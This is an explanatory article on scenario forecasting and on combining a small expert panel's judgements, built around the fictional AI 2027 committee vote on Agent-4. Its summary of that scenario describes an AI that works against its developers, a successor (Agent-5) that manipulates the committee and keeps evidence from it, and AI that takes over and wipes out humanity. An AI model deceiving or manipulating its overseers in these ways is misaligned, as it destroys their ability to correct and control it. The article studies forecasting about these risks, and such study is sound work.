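# Scenario Forecasting with a Small Expert Panel When a Few Decision-Makers Choose the Outcome

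## What this kind of forecast is, and the vote used as its example

A scenario forecast is a step-by-step account, with dates, of a future that its authors consider likely enough that others should check it against events. They start from the present, ask what would probably happen next, assume their answer is right, and ask again. Researchers have recently used scenario forecasts to think about artificial intelligence (AI), where there are few past cases to count and a handful of company heads and officials may come to make the most important decisions.

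A scenario forecast eventually reaches a choice that somebody has to make, and its writers then have to forecast that choice too. The panel is the group of experts who write the forecast, and they have no vote in the story. A decision-maker is a person whose choice the panel has to predict, and a committee is a group of decision-makers who vote. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a panel of five wrote about a committee of ten fictional members.

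Forecasters more often give the probability of one event by one date, such as a 40% chance that a certain kind of system exists by 2030. These forecasts are brief, and with enough of them anyone can score the forecaster against what happened. They don't describe how the world gets there or who has to agree to what along the way. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led the *AI 2027* panel, told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he encourages everybody to make such forecasts and sees stories as a complement to them. He said that writing out a possibility in full can show that each step of something you had dismissed makes sense, or that it has plot holes you can't fix. It also helps two people who use phrases like "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff" find out whether they disagree.

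A long story is nearly always wrong somewhere. As an illustration, if each of ten steps has an 80% chance of following from the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. So "likely enough to check" can't mean "more likely than not". In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) set himself a comparative standard. He knew of no other account that was as detailed as his and clearly more plausible.

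Readers can also misread the date in a scenario. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* because readers had taken the title for a firm prediction about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas. Their modal (most likely) year had been 2027, and their medians were somewhat later. As an illustration, suppose a panel gives an event a 6% chance of happening in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the remaining 49% spread thinly over later years. Its most likely year is 2027, but its median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. The panel could set a scenario in 2027 and give only a 24% chance that the event happens by the end of that year without contradicting itself.

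Scenario planning has a similar name but a different purpose. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, uses the term for methods that evaluate a strategy across several plausible futures. Planners pick a few uncertain features of the world, give each some possible values and combine them. For example, three guesses about when AGI will arrive (business as usual, about twenty years, about five years) and three about how hard it is to make AI safe produce nine scenarios. The planner asks how a strategy fares in each and need not rank them by likelihood. Adding features can produce too many scenarios to examine one by one. Convergence Analysis describes an exercise by Kilian and colleagues in which fourteen features allowed 15,116,544 combinations, and the researchers used a survey of experts and a computational method to pick out four.

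The two practices overlap. Convergence Analysis acknowledges that a given strategy will probably work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that the planner then has to decide which scenarios are more likely. A panel writing a scenario forecast makes that judgment from the start.

A scenario can follow two or more futures that split at a branch point. The branches share everything before that point, so a reader can attribute the difference between two endings to the choice made there, provided the authors changed nothing else at the same time.

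At a branch point the panel has to estimate a conditional probability, which is the probability of an event given that an earlier event has happened. This differs from the probability of the whole story. Suppose a panel gives a 50% chance that a leading company finds worrying but inconclusive evidence about its newest system by a certain date. If that happens, the panel gives a 60% chance that the matter goes to a committee, and if it does, a 55% chance that the members vote to continue. The story that ends in a vote to continue has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.55, or 16.5%. The story that ends in a vote to stop has a probability of 13.5%, and there is a 70% chance that no committee ever faces the question in this form. For someone who wants to know what the committee would do, the relevant figure is the 55%. The panel may be right about that figure even if no committee ever votes, although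 nobody could then check it.

The 55% also means little until the panel has fixed the decision rule, which covers what counts as a decision (including the majority required), who breaks a tie, and what happens if the members decide nothing. If ten people split 5–5 on a motion to stop using a system, the motion fails under ordinary rules and the system keeps running. If the motion is instead to keep using the system, the same split may stop it, even though the members' opinions are the same.

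### Where the method comes from

Herman Kahn (1922–1983), an American physicist who became a military strategist, worked on nuclear war at the RAND Corporation during the Cold War. He studied the likely consequences of such a war and recommended ways to improve a country's chances of surviving one. No two nuclear powers had ever fought, so he had no record to extrapolate from. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he proposed the idea of a "winnable" nuclear exchange. Pierre Wack (1922–1997), a French oil executive, brought Kahn's thinking into business in the 1970s at the London headquarters of Royal Dutch Shell and described scenario work in two articles in 1985. Shell is reputed to have anticipated both oil shocks of the 1970s. This reflects its preparation more than its forecasting, since a company that prepares for several futures has a better chance that one of them will resemble events,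 even if its planners thought another was more likely.

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay went back to a single path. He wrote it that August for a workshop on "vignettes", short histories of the future. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as having happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He complained that most storytellers know the ending first and arrange events to reach it, whereas reality runs from past to future. He also admitted to making a good deal up. When a step looked implausible and he could think of nothing better, he kept it and moved on. He fully expected the world to diverge from his account quickly, and he asked anyone who held this against him to produce a vignette of their own from 2021 with as much detail and fewer errors. That is a fair test, but he said few people were writing vignettes, so there was little to compare his with.

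The essay held up better than Kokotajlo expected. Collier credits *What 2026 looks like* with predicting training runs that cost more than $100 million, the hype of 2023 and the arrival of AI assistants in 2026. Scott Alexander, the blogger who later joined the *AI 2027* panel, lists some misses in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*: the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024 as Kokotajlo predicted, and AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he predicted. The largest miss was his prediction that AI-driven persuasion and censorship would split the internet into ideological territories, each with its own software. He told Collier that he was probably just wrong about this.

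Part of Kokotajlo's explanation bears on forecasts that depend on a few people. He had assumed that technology companies would go on moderating in favour of the left and that their opponents would leave and build their own platforms. But the companies lost interest, some changed sides, and Elon Musk bought Twitter. Owners and executives made those choices, and a trend line from 2021 would not have shown them. One essay is weak evidence for a general rule, though. Officials also chose the export controls, and Kokotajlo did foresee those, although he expected them more than a year later than they came.

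### The vote in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario period by period, like the earlier essay, and published it on 3 April 2025. Its leading American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, are fictional. By September 2027 OpenBrain has a system called Agent-4 that does AI research better than any human, and the company relies on it for much of its daily work. The safety staff then find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its developers intended.

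The signs are anomalies in tests and in readings of the system's internal activity. Each might be a quirk, but together they suggest that Agent-4 is working against the company. The worried researchers also argue, from experiments on models deliberately given bad goals, that the company's methods could not reliably detect or remove this sort of misalignment, so the lack of proof is not reassuring. Their colleagues reply that both the tests and the readings are prone to false alarms, and that a misaligned system could do little harm while other systems monitor it in a secure data centre. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to its predecessor until it knows more. Management is interested, but the company's rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind and might take the lead if the company paused alone.

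In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House worries about the AI, job losses, and a private company growing too powerful. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest. It settles for an Oversight Committee, a joint management body of company leaders and several government employees.

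The concerned researchers ask this committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are now happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a system that may be misaligned. If the company keeps trusting it, they say, there is a serious chance that AI takes over. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead. The government could protect the lead by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, but this second group considers both options extreme and unlikely.

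The two sides mostly agree on the facts. They disagree about which mistake would be worse, trusting a misaligned system or halting a sound one while a rival catches up, and about how much proof a person should want before risking either. Neither side mentions to the committee that the executives and officials who will vote stand to lose a great deal of power if the project slows down.

The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets additional safety training and more sophisticated monitoring, while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed. A member who is equally uneasy about the evidence and about China can vote for this and feel that the committee has answered the warning. But the researchers had asked the committee to stop using Agent-4, and the compromise keeps it in use, so it is in substance a way of continuing.

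From here the story has two endings, depending on whether the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 internally or 6–4 to slow down and reassess.

After the vote to continue, the company makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then helps build a superintelligence, an AI system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Government, industry and the armed forces come to rely on it, and in 2030 its successor wipes out humanity.

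After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, confirms that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. It then starts again from older models and builds systems whose reasoning people can follow. The government merges the leading American projects, which produce a superintelligence that obeys its overseers and makes a deal with its misaligned Chinese counterpart. Most people end up prosperous, and the few who control the AI hold the decisive power.

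Two of the ten members have to change their votes to get from one tally to the other. If only one did, the vote would be tied 5–5, and Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say what happens in a tie. Both results fit a simple majority rule. Under a two-thirds rule, six votes to slow down would have fallen short and Agent-4 would presumably have stayed in use, so the voting rule alone could change the ending. The panel attributes the decision to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment, but gives no reason for the decision to continue. Both pressures exist before the branch point, so they don't explain why six members vote to slow down in one ending and only four in the other.

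The authors wrote the ending that follows the vote to continue because it seemed the most plausible outcome. They added the other ending afterwards, as their best guess at how people might stay in control from the same starting point. The matching tallies therefore don't mean that they thought the two votes equally likely.

*AI 2027* is a forecast whose stated goal is predictive accuracy, and it endorses neither ending as a plan. The group behind it thinks slowing down is the better choice in the vote, but rejects many of the actions that people take in both branches and considers the slowdown ending optimistic about the technical work of aligning an AI. The group put its recommendation in a separate scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, where the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (July 2026), Alexander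 called that scenario a wish list. A critic can fault *AI 2040* for proposing something unwise, but the relevant criticism of *AI 2027* is that events would not go that way. For the vote, that criticism comes down to three questions. How can a panel predict what a committee will choose when a member as important as the chief executive hides what he wants? How much depends on who sits on the committee, given that two votes separate the endings? And what follows once the committee has voted?

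## Choosing a small expert panel and combining its judgements

To estimate how the Oversight Committee will vote on Agent-4, a panel usually needs three kinds of people. Subject experts can judge whether the warning signs would worry an informed committee member. Practised forecasters with a record on many short questions can turn a long list of reasons into a sensible probability. People who have worked with the decision-makers, or with others in their position, can say what the chief executive is like when he claims to be neutral.

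Credentials are a weak guide to who will forecast well. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study in natural resource management, found that no demographic attribute or measure of expertise clearly predicted who performed better. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to eight groups of five to nine. In the first round, the median error score was 0.032 for groups and 0.042 for individuals, and the groups' scores varied less.

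*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) reviews evidence that people who are confident, talkative or hold a lot of information tend to look more expert than they are. Past accuracy is a better sign of expertise, though a noisy one. In the paper's example, Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about fifty economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey for the second half of 2005, but his growth and inflation forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th and 32nd. Mannes, Soll and Larrick suggest that people can reliably pick out the better members of a group but not the best one.

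Nobody has a track record of forecasting votes like the one in *AI 2027*. An organiser can build a partial record for each candidate by asking questions that will be settled soon about similar decision-makers, such as whether a company will delay a product or a court will rule for the government, and scoring the answers. This takes months, and skill at such questions may not carry over to a crisis that no company has faced.

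People who know the decision-makers can also be biased. A former colleague may be the only person who can tell that the chief executive is pretending, but may also be his friend or have left the company after a quarrel. One solution is to have such people brief the panel and answer questions without giving an estimate. The panel then has one fewer judge but keeps most of the information.

### How many people, and how different

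Averaging works when members err in different directions. Jack Soll, one of the three researchers above, asks his students what value of nickels would fit in a 1.5-litre bottle. Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* reports that the guesses run from $20 to $2,000 but average $70, which is $1 more than the right answer. A single guess is off by $45 on average, the average of two guesses by $35, and the average of three by $30, so the gains shrink quickly.

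They shrink faster when people make the same mistakes. Suppose that every member's error has the same variance, and that the errors of any two members have a correlation of r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they move together exactly. The variance of the average of n estimates is then the variance of a single estimate multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With m wholly independent members the multiplier would be 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

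m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

As a panel grows, its effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/r. When r is 0.3, that limit is 3.33, so five people whose errors correlate at 0.1 have a higher effective number than a panel of any size whose errors correlate at 0.3. An organiser with money for one more member should look for someone who would be wrong for different reasons than the existing members.

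The formula leaves out any lean that all the members share on every question, such as always expecting things to happen too soon. A shared lean doesn't show up in the correlation, and averaging doesn't reduce it. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) gives a condition for when a combined estimate beats that of a randomly chosen member, and the condition counts both the variance of the combined estimate and the square of the group's average bias. For example, if five people share a lean of 10 percentage points, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.3, the typical error of their average is about 16.6 points. Adding ninety-five more people like them reduces it to 14.9, while removing the lean from the original five reduces it to 13.3.

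Mannes and colleagues tested whether the average of a few well-chosen judges could be as accurate as the average of everyone. They used about 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices from 40 sets of laboratory data, and about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009. For each question, they ranked the judges on past accuracy. They then compared the errors of the top judge alone, the average of the top two to ten, and the average of everyone with the error of the average judge.

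In the laboratory data, when the researchers ranked judges on their whole record, the top judge's error was 25% lower than the average judge's. Averaging all the judges cut the error by 37%, and the small crowds cut it by 42%. Among the economists, the corresponding figures were 10%, 21% and 24%. The small crowds clearly beat the top judge, but their advantage over the full crowd was smaller. Taking all the small sizes together, that advantage was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons, where the researchers had ranked economists on their latest forecast alone.

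The same team published the work as *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014). Olsson and Loveday (2015), in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, report that crowds of roughly 5 to 13 did best in that version, and that it recommended taking the top five. Olsson and Loveday also tested selection methods on American and European economic forecasts, with full crowds of 20 to 58 people. Crowds chosen by ranking forecasters over the previous four quarters had a squared error 16% below the full crowd's on average. Another method had an error 26% below the full crowd's. It started with everyone and repeatedly removed the person whose departure most improved the group's past accuracy, which left about ten people.

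That method can keep a mediocre forecaster whose mistakes offset the others' and drop a good one who repeats what the rest say. Budescu and Chen, in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, also selected people for what they added to the group. With 1,233 judges and almost 200 current events, weighting judges by this contribution beat both equal weights and weights based on each judge's own accuracy.

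Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, provides contrary evidence. In *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, one of its employees looked at yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters. The combined forecasts of the five people with the best reputation scores were worse than those of all the other forecasters. Groups of twenty or more top forecasters did better, but never clearly beat the full crowd. These results may reflect the use of volunteers more than the effect of selection, since a handful of volunteers can leave old forecasts standing while a crowd of hundreds keeps updating. The reputation score may also be a poor measure of skill. In the comments, a reader pointed out that Mannes and colleagues' published study covered 90 data sets and found select crowds better, "although not by much".

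*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), a preprint that compares prediction markets with polls, found the two equally good at identifying elite forecasters and advises managers to find and use small, select crowds. An organiser who wants people able to discuss one AI company's management committee rarely has hundreds of candidates anyway. A panel of five to about twelve members seems reasonable, with the larger number when nobody knows which candidates are good forecasters.

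A panel that votes yes or no has another reason to stay small. Mirta Galesic and colleagues found that groups of about five to seven are likely to outperform larger ones on questions such as who will win an election, according to the Santa Fe Institute. A large group's majority nearly always picks the answer most people would give, even when that answer is wrong. For example, if each person has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 40% chance on the other half, one person is right 65% of the time, a majority of three 66%, and a majority of 101 only 51%. Giving probabilities instead of votes partly avoids this problem, because a member who is barely convinced can say 55%.

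### From private estimates to a single number

RAND researchers developed the Delphi method during the Cold War to collect expert opinion in rounds. Members answer privately, see the group's answers without names, and answer again. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a shorter version with two rounds and an open discussion between them.

Suppose five people use it to forecast the vote on Agent-4. The facilitator first writes the question so that everyone answers the same one: what is the probability that Agent-4 stays in use if the committee votes in October 2027, a simple majority is needed to stop internal use, and a tie leaves the system running? Each member then studies the material alone and sends in the lowest plausible probability, the highest, a best estimate and the reasons for that estimate. Asking for the extremes first makes people think about how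 they could be wrong before they settle on a number.

The best estimates are 10, 15, 40, 50 and 80%. The facilitator circulates them without names, together with the reasons. In discussion, the two members with the lowest estimates explain that they counted the chief executive's compromise as a slowdown, although it keeps Agent-4 in use. The member at 80% once worked for a similar executive and thinks the compromise will win over the other decision-makers. The facilitator clarifies the question and asks for second estimates, again in private and with no need for consensus. The two lowest estimates rise to 20 and 30%, and the others stay the same.

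The first estimates have to be private because people readily reveal their opinions. Soll and two colleagues asked participants to seek a second opinion on the height of a Chicago building, and 40% chose a question that included their own guess, according to the Fuqua School of Business. Three quarters of those who wanted to look competent did so, as did a quarter of those who wanted to avoid influencing the adviser. A respected panel member who opens the meeting with "I'd say 70%" likewise influences four people at once.

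The panel's forecasts are now 20, 30, 40, 50 and 80%. The mean is 44% and the median is 40%. To find the geometric mean of odds, the panel converts each probability p into odds of p/(1 − p), which gives 0.25, 0.43, 0.67, 1 and 4. The fifth root of their product is 0.78, which converts back to a probability of 0.78/1.78, or about 44%.

The choice of method hardly matters here, but it would if the member at 80% had said 99%. The median would stay at 40% and the mean would rise to 48%, but the geometric mean of odds would jump to 60%, because odds of 99 to 1 are about twenty-five times odds of 4 to 1. With that last method, a single answer of 0% or 100% would force the combined result to the same value.

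The median is therefore the safer choice when somebody may have misread the question or be pushing an extreme figure to move the result. But it doesn't reflect how far the outer estimates are from the middle. The mean uses every estimate and limits any one person's influence, so it suits a panel whose members have all thought about the question and whose answers lie in the middle of the probability range. The geometric mean of odds is better for rare events, if members distinguish carefully between small probabilities. If one says 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000, the mean is about 1 in 200, almost what it would be if the second person had said zero. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1 in 1,000. The Metaculus employee calls it "probably better" for yes-or-no questions in general.

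Metaculus's own algorithm also gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the combined forecast towards 0 or 100%. In the employee's comparison, it mostly beat the simpler methods. Pushing a forecast towards the extremes makes sense if members hold separate evidence that points the same way, since together they know more than any one of them. If they have all read the same memo, doing so makes the panel overconfident. Weights are hard to estimate from a short record, and equal weights often do as well or better.

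A scenario forecast multiplies several probabilities, so the result can depend on whether the panel averages its members' estimates before or after multiplying. Suppose one member thinks there is an 80% chance that the matter reaches a committee and a 20% chance that the committee then votes to continue, while another puts these chances at 20% and 80%. Each member gives the whole scenario a 16% chance. But if the panel averages each step first, it gets 50% for both steps and 25% for the scenario, which is higher than either member believes. Members should therefore estimate the whole scenario as well as its steps, and the panel should say which of these it has averaged.

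### Panels that have worked on AI scenarios

According to AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote its content, and Alexander rewrote their text to make it more readable. The four cover much of the expertise such a panel needs. Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI, and Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Larsen had done AI safety research and founded an advocacy organisation, and Dean specialises in forecasting the production and use of AI chips. None of their published biographies mentions work in the White House or on Chinese politics, although the fictional committee includes officials and the Chinese rival drives much of its debate.

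They drew on many other people. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, made independent forecasts for the research on timelines, company revenue and how quickly AI would improve once it could do AI research. Hundreds of people reviewed drafts, and nearly eighty agreed to be named, including Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about rapid progress, and Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board when it dismissed its chief executive in 2023. But the writers decide which comments to accept, and a reviewer who thinks the whole premise is wrong can't easily correct it through comments, so the judgement about the committee's vote was that of four people.

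The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, consulted more widely for its AI scenarios. It invited 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, sent them drafts in September 2024 and held feedback sessions that November, using some elements of Delphi. Some experts who missed the sessions sent comments until April 2025. CFG had first assumed that a state-backed arms race would end in acute conflict, but some experts thought a long stand-off was also plausible, so CFG wrote both endings.

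CFG left out people with direct ties to industry so that commercial interests wouldn't affect the scenarios. This is a drawback for any forecast that depends on company leaders, since most of the people who know them best work for them. Former employees can partly fill this gap, and CFG's experts included one, Kokotajlo. CFG also decided against assigning likelihoods, so its experts' estimates can't be combined or scored.

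An earlier workshop did produce numbers. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, brought together about 20 people for two days. Each team included technical experts, policy experts and at least one professional forecaster, and estimated how various policies would change the world of 2030. Five or six people on average answered each question, and the organisers reported the median. The estimated chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on policy towards AI hardware. With so few people answering, one or two changes of mind could remove much of that difference. Metaculus said the figures had "low to moderate resilience".

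The Forecasting Research Institute chose a large panel. In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, begun in 2025, it puts repeated rounds of questions to several hundred computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and to experienced forecasters for comparison. If their errors correlate at 0.3, several hundred people are equivalent to only about 3.3 independent ones, so the panel's size adds little to the accuracy of the overall median, though it does allow comparisons between professions. Repeated questions with near deadlines also produce the individual track records an organiser would need to choose a smaller panel.

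These groups overlap. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among CFG's 20 experts, and Zershaaneh Qureshi of Convergence Analysis advised CFG and reviewed *AI 2027*. CFG also studied *What 2026 looks like* and used computing projections from *AI 2027* as upper limits for its own. If the two projects agree about how fast computing power will grow, their findings are not independent.

### When everyone shares an outlook

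Expert panels are prone to correlated errors. Olsson and Loveday cite studies that found such errors among sports forecasters, sales managers and intensive-care doctors, probably because experts in a field have similar data and training. They also mention the tonsillectomies that doctors routinely performed on children until the 1960s, often without need. Doctors had little information and copied one another, so a second opinion was worth very little.

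A panel on advanced AI is in a similar position. Its members read the same few forecasts, and many have worked for the same companies and non-profits. People who worry about misaligned AI are more likely to spend months on a scenario about it than people who think the idea is silly. The panel's members may still be right, but if they overestimate how much evidence would alarm a chief executive, they may all do so, and no way of averaging their estimates would reveal it.

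Recruiting a socially diverse panel helps only a little. Stephanie de Oliveira Chen and Richard Nisbett compared social diversity, such as differences of gender, race or religion, with differences in how people judge. They found that diversity raised the accuracy of groups of eight only marginally across nine tasks (University of Michigan, *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions*). People from similar backgrounds can also think quite differently. For the vote on Agent-4, an official who has watched a cabinet back down and a corporate lawyer who has advised divided boards would probably add more than a fifth AI researcher from another country.

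Organisers also have to tolerate the disagreement that a varied panel produces. Soll and his colleagues asked people to imagine owning a company and relying on four consultants to predict its value. People who saw only the consultants' specialities preferred a varied group, while those who saw only the predictions had more trust in consultants who agreed with each other. An organiser who behaves the same way will recruit a varied panel and then trust it less when its members disagree.

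Discussion corrects misreadings, like the one about the compromise, but people also drift towards whoever sounds sure. One remedy is to hold several separate discussions. In an experiment whose abstract appears on Conversational Leadership, 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of the groups' answers was substantially more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers, and averaging as few as four groups was more accurate than averaging thousands of individuals. Those questions had known answers, so it was probably easier for a group to recognise who was right than it would be in forecasting. Still, a panel of twelve could split into three groups of four that don't confer until each has an estimate.

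Another approach is to pay for criticism. The AI Futures Project offers $100 for finding an error in its work, at least $250 for changing its authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for writing a high-quality alternative scenario. The last offer is the most useful for countering a shared outlook because it pays somebody to start from different premises, although the authors still judge what counts as high quality.

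Before averaging the estimates, the facilitator can also check for shared evidence by asking each member which fact moved their estimate most. If five members say 55% and four of them name the same article about a chief executive, the panel has closer to two independent opinions than five.

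## Writing the path to the decision and choosing the branches

A panel forecasting a vote first has to work out what situation the committee will face. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors had seen no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through. They have described how they wrote their own scenario, so other panels can copy the procedure and see where it goes wrong.

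### From the present to the decision

The writers begin with what they can measure. For 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic efficiency and scores on standard tests. For 2027 they also used a trend from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. METR had found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that.

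A system that can do one-hour tasks today would do eleven-hour tasks in two years at the slower rate and sixty-four-hour tasks at the faster one. Kokotajlo and colleagues assumed that the trend would keep speeding up, which led them to forecast an AI in March 2027 that could usually complete software tasks that take a person years. They then had to judge whether this was enough to outdo the best programmers, and they were very unsure.

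Next, the writers take a short period and ask what the systems can do, who knows about it, and how those people would react. In the story's February 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team, the president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. The writers take these events as given when they write March.

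Writing a scenario period by period can reveal motives that forecasters would miss in a general argument. In Jasmine Sun's *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), Kokotajlo recalled an unpublished scenario from his time at OpenAI. He realised that once one company had pulled a few months ahead, the others would have an interest in calling for safety rules because they were no longer winning.

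The writers then check each period for consistency. Some checks are arithmetic. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that OpenBrain spends billions of dollars on people who record themselves doing long tasks, and they calculate in a note that 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour for 2,000 hours a year would cost $4 billion. Other checks concern who knows what. Early in 2027 only about 200 people at the company and 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do, so it makes sense that the October leak shocks foreign governments.

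Dates are easy to get wrong, even with many reviewers. After the vote to continue, OpenBrain builds Agent-5, which sets out to win the committee's trust in November 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this isn't hard, partly because the committee decided "months ago" that things were probably fine and nothing bad has happened since. But the committee voted in October, so it has seen two quiet months at most. The error is small, but it affects how easily Agent-5 should be able to win the members' trust, since a few quiet weeks should reassure them much less than half a year would.

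The writers reached an ending, scrapped the draft and started again many times. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) dates the first draft to January 2024. Kokotajlo told Sun that the draft they eventually published dates from December 2024, when more than 100 people commented on it. He estimated that the whole project took five people working full time for more than half a year. His 2021 essay had taken him about two months of half-time work.

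Rewriting lets the authors correct the beginning using what they learned from writing the end, and remove steps that real events have made obsolete. In an early draft, the California AI safety bill SB 1047 became law. The real bill failed, and the published scenario includes no meaningful regulation.

But rewriting can also recreate a problem Kokotajlo had complained about, that storytellers know the ending first, because anyone writing a fifth draft knows how the previous four ended. The team kept rewriting until it had a scenario it found plausible, though it wasn't aiming for a particular ending. Writers who work this way may be quicker to discard a draft that surprises them. A panel can partly guard against this by keeping its old drafts. If the decision about Agent-4 went to a committee in six of eight drafts and the president made it alone in the other two, the panel has a second branch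 to consider and a reason not to treat the committee's role as certain.

Trends don't help with some steps. Kokotajlo told Sun that for politics, the team asked think-tank staff, congressional staffers and others who work on AI policy. Nobody knew who would win the 2028 presidential election, so the team chose JD Vance as its best guess, and Kokotajlo warned against reading much into that choice. Guessing who will hold office is a weakness in a forecast that depends on officials, and a panel should mark such guesses so that readers don't give them the same weight as the computing figures.

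Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their uncertainty increases sharply after 2026, because from then on AI does much of the AI research. Each advance speeds up the next, so straight-line extrapolation stops being reliable. During 2027 the systems go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to beating people at everything. The team thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking between about ten weeks and five years. Their uncertainty rises again just before the vote, because by then they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields. They compare this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. At both points they stopped to hold role-play exercises, which they used for ideas.

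The vote therefore comes after the point where evidence becomes scarce. Its date, the strength of the warning signs and DeepCent's two-month lag all depend on guesses about 2027. The panel can still ask how ten people would vote with a rival two months behind, but it should also ask about lags of two weeks and a year, because it can't be confident which of these the committee will face.

### Which year to write about

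According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027 when the team began the first draft. By publication it had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning about a one-in-five chance that things go at least that fast.

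By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's had moved to the start of 2035. The *Washington Post* exaggerated the change in Kokotajlo's forecast by comparing his new median with the old most likely year, 2027. Counting from the middle of each starting year, his median had moved by about two and a half years, but the *Post*'s comparison suggests three and a half. Later in the year, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's timelines had become slightly shorter.

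A panel that moves its story from 2027 to 2030 has to forecast the committee's vote again, even if it keeps every other step. The United States will have a new president in January 2029, who will appoint different officials, and OpenBrain could have a new chief executive by then. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario also set in 2027, argues that events would unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035, and that their course depends more on how fast AI improves once it can do research than on when that begins. This may be right about the pressure of competition, but it is less convincing about a particular committee.

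### What makes a good branch point

A panel can follow only a few alternatives in detail. If it is interested in the decisions of a few people, it should look for a moment when the choice is still open, when a small number of people make it, and when the futures that follow differ greatly. *AI 2027* contains several candidates:

| Moment in the story | Who chooses | Is the choice open? | How different are the futures? |
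|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027: nationalise OpenBrain? | The president | Doubtful, since the advisers he relies on oppose it | Unclear, since the same staff might carry on |
| October 2027: keep using Agent-4? | Ten committee members | Yes | Very |
| November 2027, after the vote to continue: accept China's offer of a treaty to pause? | The president, advised by OpenBrain's leaders | Only formally | Probably very |

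In November, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions and most Americans favour negotiating, which makes that choice look promising. But by then Agent-5 is influencing the committee and making sure its members never see evidence that would make them stop. A panel forecasting their decisions would have to predict Agent-5's behaviour as well as theirs. October is therefore close to the last point at which knowing the decision-makers helps much.

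An October branch point may still be later than ideal, since by then the company already depends on Agent-4 and has a rival close behind. In 2025 Kokotajlo told Sun that the team was working on two more endings, which would branch off earlier.

A branch can start from a technical result instead of a choice. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published by the European think tank CFG, presents five scenarios with more than one ending each. In "The Plateau", a company called FrontierAI bets on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model, and the ending depends on the result. If the run disappoints, investors pull out, but cheap and modest AI tools spread through everyday life. If it succeeds, others copy the breakthrough, hackers strip the safeguards from a freely available model, and a wave of cybercrime follows.

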